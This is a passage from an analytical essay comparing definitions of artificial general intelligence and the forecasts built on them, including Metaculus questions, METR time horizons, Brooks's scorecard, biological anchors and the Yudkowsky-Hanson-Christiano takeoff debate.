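*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader framework from Google DeepMind. Shane Legg, who wrote the earlier definition with Hutter, is a co-author. The framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. "Problem solving" here means finding solutions in particular domains, so listing it separately doesn't contradict the thesis that intelligence is general problem solving.

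Testers would give the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people in the sample that the machine outperforms. They wouldn't combine these percentages into a total, so a machine couldn't make up for bad memory with good mathematics. A machine that lags behind people in any faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

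The framework takes the critics' concerns more seriously than Hendrycks's definition does:

- Physical skill: controlling a body or a robot counts as part of generation. The framework doesn't cover touch and smell in detail, and allows that a system may not need every sense.
- Motivation: setting goals and sticking to them is an executive function. What a system tends to do, such as take risks, is a separate matter.
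- Social cognition: the machine has to read expressions, understand other people's beliefs, cooperate and negotiate. Persuasion and deception also count as abilities, though potentially harmful ones.
- Learning over time: there are six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others, and a system should retain what it learns.

Neisser and Bruiger would still object that being able to set a goal is different from caring about it. The framework also treats social learning as an ability, and doesn't require a system to have grown up among people.

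The main weakness of Burnell and colleagues' approach is that it has produced no verdict on whether current systems have general intelligence. They show only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are missing for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore launched a competition to build tests, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

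The two frameworks also treat notes differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long records and searches as workarounds that hide a lack of memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Testing the whole system better predicts what it will do in an afternoon. The missing memory matters more for work that lasts weeks, because the record gets longer and harder to use.

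### Six standards for the same machines

Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions like OpenAI's because economic value is a poor sign of intelligence. An iPhone, for example, can earn billions without being intelligent. Marcus and his co-authors cite a 2025 estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but it is too old to reflect what Astra can do.

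An embodied standard demands more ability in the physical world. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, from a robotics group at Brown University, compares language models to very sophisticated calculators for words and rejects language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence. Elephants are intelligent without writing sonnets, which shows that intelligence doesn't require language, but not that language is never enough to reveal it.

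| Definition | What it requires | What it omits | What the latest evidence says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reaching goals in a wide range of environments | How the system works, how it learned and where its goals come from | Models succeed in many digital environments and far fewer physical ones. Nobody can compute an exact score. |
| Chollet | Learning new skills efficiently, given what the system already knows | Bodies, and the motives for learning | Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but how much relevant practice it had in training is unknown. |
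| Hendrycks and colleagues | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Movement, touch, choosing goals and most social skills | GPT-5 got 57 out of 100. The paper has no scores for later models. |
| Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind | No serious weakness in any of ten faculties, compared with adults | How the system works, and what it tends to do | They have scored no real system, and several tests don't exist yet. |
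| OpenAI | Working autonomously and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Abilities that nobody pays for | Probably not met: Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench, and robots are still unreliable at much physical work. |
| Embodied standard | Sensing and acting well in the physical world, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | The intelligence of people who can't move | Not met: robots have tidied some unfamiliar homes, but not reliably. |

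### Who moved the goalposts?

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master tasks that people once thought required human intellect. Marcus and his co-authors complain instead that people who say current systems are AGI have weakened the term. One way to check both complaints is to read what people wrote before these machines existed.

Critics who emphasise motives and bodies have mostly kept the same criteria for intelligence. Neisser wrote about growth, emotion and multiple motives in 1963, and Dreyfus wrote about the body in 1972. Chollet has introduced harder puzzles as machines mastered the old ones, but he had already published his definition of intelligence in 2019. The complaint that critics keep changing their criteria is fairer against anyone who accepted Turing's test until a machine passed it.

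The history of the term better supports the charge that proponents chose an easy goal. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that could do essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg independently suggested it in 2001 for a book, which used it for systems that had some self-understanding and autonomous self-control and could learn to solve problems unknown when they were built. Chen and colleagues don't require autonomy, so their goal is easier than the book's.

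But Marcus and his co-authors exaggerate when they say the original understanding stayed broadly stable for many years. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't require a system to choose its own goals. A model could do very well by that definition and still need someone to tell it what to work on.

Chen and colleagues' lower standard is reasonable for asking whether machines have any general intelligence, because many intelligent people would score well below 100 on Hendrycks's scale. But it is too low for asking whether machines match human minds, because it makes exceptions for moving, learning from little data and deciding what to do, which together make up a large part of human life.

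People can avoid both charges by choosing a test in advance. Huang named no test that Astra could have failed when he said that AGI had arrived. Marcus answered with ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed, with the standard that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus also co-wrote Hendrycks's definition.

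## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Unlike Huang, Herbert Simon said in advance what would count as success. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a lecture that Simon gave in November 1957, predicted four things within ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
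- A computer would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the field's progress two years before Simon's deadline. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A leading scientist had praised another program for a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found the same proof credited to Pappus, in about 300 AD. Dreyfus was right that Simon would miss his deadline. But he also wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and he lost to a chess program in 1967.

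The chess prediction came true in 1997, after forty years instead of ten. The theorem prediction took about as long, if we count a 1996 program that settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics you ask, and the psychology prediction was wrong.

In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He also expected flexible senses and limbs to take much longer than thinking. This made his forecast bolder, because "any work" includes manual work such as plumbing, so machines would need those senses and limbs by 1985 and the ability to think well before then.

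Simon was right that machines would automate thinking before physical work, but he was badly wrong about the dates. In 2026 people can argue seriously about whether software has reached general intelligence, but nobody can argue that robots do all physical work. His forecast for thinking was therefore at least forty years too early, and the error in his forecast for physical work grows each year that it remains unfulfilled.

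Excitement and disappointment can both mislead forecasters. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) concludes that experts may get so excited about advances in their field that they understate the difficulties. That is a fair reading of Simon, but the post also described most AI of its day as really just machine learning, a label that gives little indication of what machine learning could later do.

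### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. The table compares the two questions. The weaker one is an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and the stronger one is the version in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

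| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences where you need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
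| Mathematics or programming | Do as well as a 75th-percentile student on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car |

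In both cases, a single system has to do everything. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer includes the minimum of 75% in each subject.

Only the stronger question requires a robot, so it is tempting to read the gap between the two dates as the time that forecasters expect robotics to take. The dates moved a lot during 2026:

| Copy of the forecasts | Weakly general | General | Gap |
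|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | More than 4½ years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Just over 4 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Just over 3 years |

The model car can't explain the whole gap, because other parts of the stronger question are harder too. It requires a two-hour Turing test with a judge who is looking for weaknesses, which is much harder than the five-minute conversations in the version GPT-4.5 passed.

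The weaker question also has obstacles that have little to do with ability. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, and developers who train on much of the web can't easily promise that their training data contains fewer than ten SAT papers. If these obstacles delay the date for the weaker question, the two forecast dates may be closer together than the dates when AI reaches the two levels of ability.

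Between Metaculus's June and October figures, the weaker date moved about nine months earlier and the stronger one more than two years earlier. The big news in that period was about software, so if forecasters had mainly been waiting for a dexterous robot, we might expect the stronger date to have moved less. They may think that better software will speed up robotics, or they may be answering the question in the title and paying little attention to the car requirement. Asking the same people the same question without the car would help to separate these explanations.

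In the October copy, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI runs from September 2026 to November 2029. This range can start about a month before the copy was made because the answer is the date when a suitable system was first publicly described, even if judges accept it later. Forecasters therefore gave a fair chance that such a system already existed.

A third question is how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. The median answer is 28 months. Counted from September 2027, that gives about January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the system that can build a model car. A different and much smaller group answered this question, and adding a median delay to a median date doesn't necessarily give the median date for superintelligence. But someone could consistently expect superintelligence to come first if they think it may not include the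 ability to handle physical objects.

### Every task and every job

LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a forecast that leaves out physical work but is still not early, which suggests that physical work is not the main reason for later dates. LEAP is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the survey took place in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

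AI Impacts, a research group, used two definitions when it surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. High-level machine intelligence meant that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour meant that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions included physical work and concerned what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone chose to use them.

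| Forecast | Includes physical work? | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One task | 2030 |
| LEAP, every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | 2116 |

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's panellists gave a median 80% chance that most superforecasters would agree AGI had arrived before 2100.

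LEAP's definition doesn't include a model car task, as Metaculus's does, yet its date is about twenty years later. Some of the gap may come from who answered and when, since LEAP ran its survey before Opus 5 and Astra. But the word "every" also makes a big difference. Suppose there were only ten occupations, each with a 90% chance of automation by 2035. If those chances were independent, the chance of automating all ten by then would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

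The chances that machines will be able to do different occupations are linked, and how closely depends on what intelligence is. If it is one general capacity, a machine that can do the work of a very good lawyer should soon be able to do the work of a very good architect, so requiring machines to do every occupation adds little delay to the forecast. If each occupation depends heavily on its own apprenticeship, machines will learn some long after others, and that requirement could add decades.

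The two AI Impacts dates are harder to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers predicted that machines would reach the second milestone 69 years after the first. AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. People who got the question about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. They may have remembered parts of those jobs that people don't think of when asked about "tasks".

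In the previous year's survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164, so in one year the first moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. These numbers are good evidence that researchers expected faster progress than before, but they don't reliably indicate when any particular event will happen.

### Extending the trend in task lengths

Forecasters can also measure past progress and assume it will continue. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

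In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the present horizon is h and the doubling time is d months, then after t months

horizon = h × 2^(t/d)

By May 2026 the longest horizon had reached at least 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Seven more doublings would bring it to 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would take just over four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at the four months that several recent estimates suggest.

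Treating this as a forecast of AGI assumes that how long a task takes people measures how hard it is for machines. That is reasonable within software, but it fails badly for movement, as Moravec's paradox shows. Catching a ball takes a person a second, but it may be much harder for a machine than a proof that takes a mathematician a week.

You also have to assume that a year's work differs from an afternoon's only in length. METR found that programmers who were new to a project took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as the people who maintained it. A horizon of 16 hours for a newcomer might be only one to three hours for a maintainer. An employee who spends a year on a project gains the maintainer's advantage as she learns, while a model that can't retain what it learns starts again as a newcomer.

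A 50% success rate is also low. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. On that assumption, a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work may have to wait much longer than the main trend suggests.

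Most of METR's tasks have clear goals, and a computer can score the results. Simon and Newell warned in 1957 that most executive decisions are not like this. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for instance, means finding words instead of numbers, and it is hard to say what makes an educational system good. Wiblin (2026) considers the gap between clean tasks like METR's and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The tests he describes include simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

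In METR's tests, models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones, but improved at about the same rate on both. This is some evidence that progress on clean tasks can carry over to messier ones. However, even the messiest tasks were much tidier than running a café, and none required winning a new colleague's trust.

The trend is a reasonable basis for forecasting general problem solving in digital environments, but a poor one for forecasting a machine that can do everything people do, because the tasks leave out most of the abilities that critics think will take a long time to develop.

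### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks also addresses those missing abilities in a list of dated predictions about robots, AI and space travel, which he published on 1 January 2018 and has scored every year since. Many of the predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) claims some success in predicting language models. He had predicted that the next big idea in AI would become widely accepted between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key work, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. He had also expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, which he now thinks was too optimistic.

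His predictions about robots have mostly been too optimistic. He had hoped that by 2025 a lab would demonstrate a robot that could carry a package from a van into a house, but he saw nothing close to it. He points out that four-year-olds can go through a house they have never seen, climb its stairs and open doors with unfamiliar handles. No robot he considers suitable for homes had shown that it could get around a cluttered house with even one step to climb.

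By the middle of the year he was confident enough to score two predictions early. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, rules out before 2028 both the delivery robot and one that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He expects even longer waits for other things:

| Event | Brooks's prediction |
|---|---|
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 |
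| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 |
| A robot that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

This is a more useful record than most forecasters provide, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Someone who said in 2018 that nothing on the list would happen before 2100 would have an excellent score so far on the robots. Brooks also judges his own predictions, and he denies that Waymo's cars are what people meant by driverless taxis because human staff can give them instructions remotely. That is a real difference, but a passenger in a car with nobody in the driver's seat might still call it a driverless taxi.

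Brooks's best reason for expecting slow progress is his distinction between situated and embodied machines. A situated machine responds to what is happening around it. An embodied one also exchanges forces with its surroundings, as when it supports someone who is about to fall. He thinks current training treats robots like characters in a video game and is meant to remove the effects of force and inertia that make real bodies hard to control. If he is right, good results on a screen are weak evidence of when robots will be safe to lean on.

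Brooks's predictions contradict the short forecasts less than they seem to. The Metaculus question requires only one robot to assemble one car, which could happen years before good robot hands are generally available. A company could also automate most office work before anyone builds the robot dog he predicts.

### Estimating from brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to use biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. By this she meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation.

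Her lowest estimate came from a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, it performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Her highest came from evolution. She guessed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment performed about 10²⁵ operations a second between them, and that this had gone on for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

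These estimates are called biological anchors. Cotra put only 5% of her weight on the lifetime anchor and 10% on the evolution anchor. Most of the rest went to anchors in between, which depended on how large a neural network would need to be and how much data it would need for training. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

The table compares the two extremes with real training runs. The GPT-4 figure comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, and the Grok 4 figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

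| | Operations | Compared with a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 times |
| A human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ times |

Developers therefore passed the lifetime anchor between 2020 and 2023, but they remain far from the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ operations. If training runs grew fourfold every year, it would take about 24 years to get there from Grok 4, and nobody could afford to sustain that growth at anything near present prices.

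The right anchor depends on how much a child is born with. If Turing was right that a child's brain is like a mostly blank notebook, nearly all of a person's intelligence develops after birth, and the lifetime anchor is the natural one. But GPT-4 was trained with twenty times as much computation as that anchor and still fell far short of an educated adult on Hendrycks's scale. Either its training used computation much less efficiently than a child does, or something other than computation was missing.

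Spelke's work on what babies know suggests one possible answer. If evolution supplied part of the learning, we have to include some of evolution's work in the estimate, which raises it. How far it should rise is unclear. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain, so it can't hold encyclopaedic knowledge. It may hold a very good way to learn, though, and something short, like the combination to a safe, can take a long search to find.

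The evolution anchor is better understood as a generous upper limit on the computation engineers will need than as an estimate of it, because engineers don't have to find intelligence the way evolution did. Evolution tried changes at random, and most of its 10⁴¹ operations went into keeping animals such as worms and fish alive, with no selection for anything like science. People can design a learning method, test it in an afternoon and copy what worked.

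Neither anchor includes what children learn from other people. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so all human brains together have performed at most about 10³⁵ operations. A machine might need a large part of that computation to work out human knowledge from scratch, but it needs far less if it can read. Henrich's view of human intelligence could therefore support a later forecast or an earlier one, depending on how much of our knowledge is in text.

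The objections from bodies and motives don't fit on this scale. If a machine needs to handle objects to learn about them, more computation with the same text won't help. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made a more general complaint, that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer much about what one requires from the operations of the other. Moravec's 1988 forecast supports this complaint. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10¹³ operations a second and expected a supercomputer to do it by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to program one to think like a person.

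The anchors gave no way to tell which weights were right, but they were still useful because Cotra made her assumptions explicit. A reader who disagreed about childhood or evolution could change the weights and see how the forecast date changed.

### From chimpanzees to people

Forecasters also disagree about how fast things will change once machines approach human ability. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet human technology, which has taken people to the Moon, is far more advanced than the sticks chimpanzees use to fish for termites.

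Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that fairly small improvements in the design of a mind can produce enormous gains in ability. If so, a machine might seem no more impressive than a chimpanzee and overtake us soon afterwards, especially if it could improve its own design. He and others call this a hard takeoff, or "foom".

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, thinks ability comes mainly from content, a huge collection of separate tools, facts and methods, and much less from a few deep design principles. He thinks our ancestors pulled ahead because they could share and keep innovations. He expects AI to advance in the same piecemeal way, with many firms copying and trading with each other and no single machine far in front.

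Hanson's view once led him to forecast that human-level AI would arrive very late. In 2012 he reported asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10%, which at a steady rate meant another two to four centuries. That forecast now looks badly wrong because it assumed that each speciality would have to progress separately, whereas a single method of training language models advanced many of them at once. Hanson was closer to the truth about the firms, since several companies have stayed within months of each other.

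In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted the facts about chimpanzees but explained them differently. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so they are much worse at both than animals with similar brains could have been. When our ancestors began to benefit from culture, selection started to favour abilities it had not favoured before, and progress was fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful. They are unlikely to leave such a large improvement until the last moment, so Christiano expects a series of increasingly useful machines instead of a sudden jump.

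The difference between these views showed in two forecasts from 2021 of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Two companies reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, since he also thought it unlikely.

The argument from chimpanzees is much weaker if cumulative culture produced most of the human advantage. People have had brains of about the present size for more than 200,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. Someone born 50,000 years ago probably had a brain as good as an astronaut's but lacked everything people have learned since, so most of the progress from stick tools to Moon landings did not come from better brains.

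Yudkowsky can reply that a chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't learn algebra, so something about our brains had to change before culture could build up. That is true, and Henrich's model of skill in a population shows how both sides could be partly right. In the example of 4,000 people whose skill slowly declined, a typical copy fell short by 9. If a slightly better brain reduces that shortfall to 8.5, skill rises by about 0.37 each generation. Over many generations, that small change adds up to a large gain in skill, although no individual has become much cleverer.

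This suggests that the important threshold for machines is being able to improve on one another's work without people correcting it. Passing that threshold need not make any single machine much more intelligent. Language models also started with most of what people have written down, so they have already had much of the benefit our ancestors got from culture and can't get it again.

But machines may also benefit from culture faster than we did. A person needs about twenty years to learn what her society can teach her, and each new person has to start again. Developers can copy a trained model and everything it has learned in minutes, and a thousand copies can read a discovery on the day one of them makes it. If sharing knowledge made people powerful, machines that share it this quickly could advance rapidly even if Yudkowsky is wrong about brains.

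A thousand copies of a machine would still have to wait for a crop to grow or a drug trial to finish, and they may all share the same mistake. We should expect the fastest progress where machines can check their own results, as in mathematics, and slower progress where they have to wait for physical processes.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, and at that rate it takes about 23 years to double, so neither kind of takeoff has happened yet by his measure.
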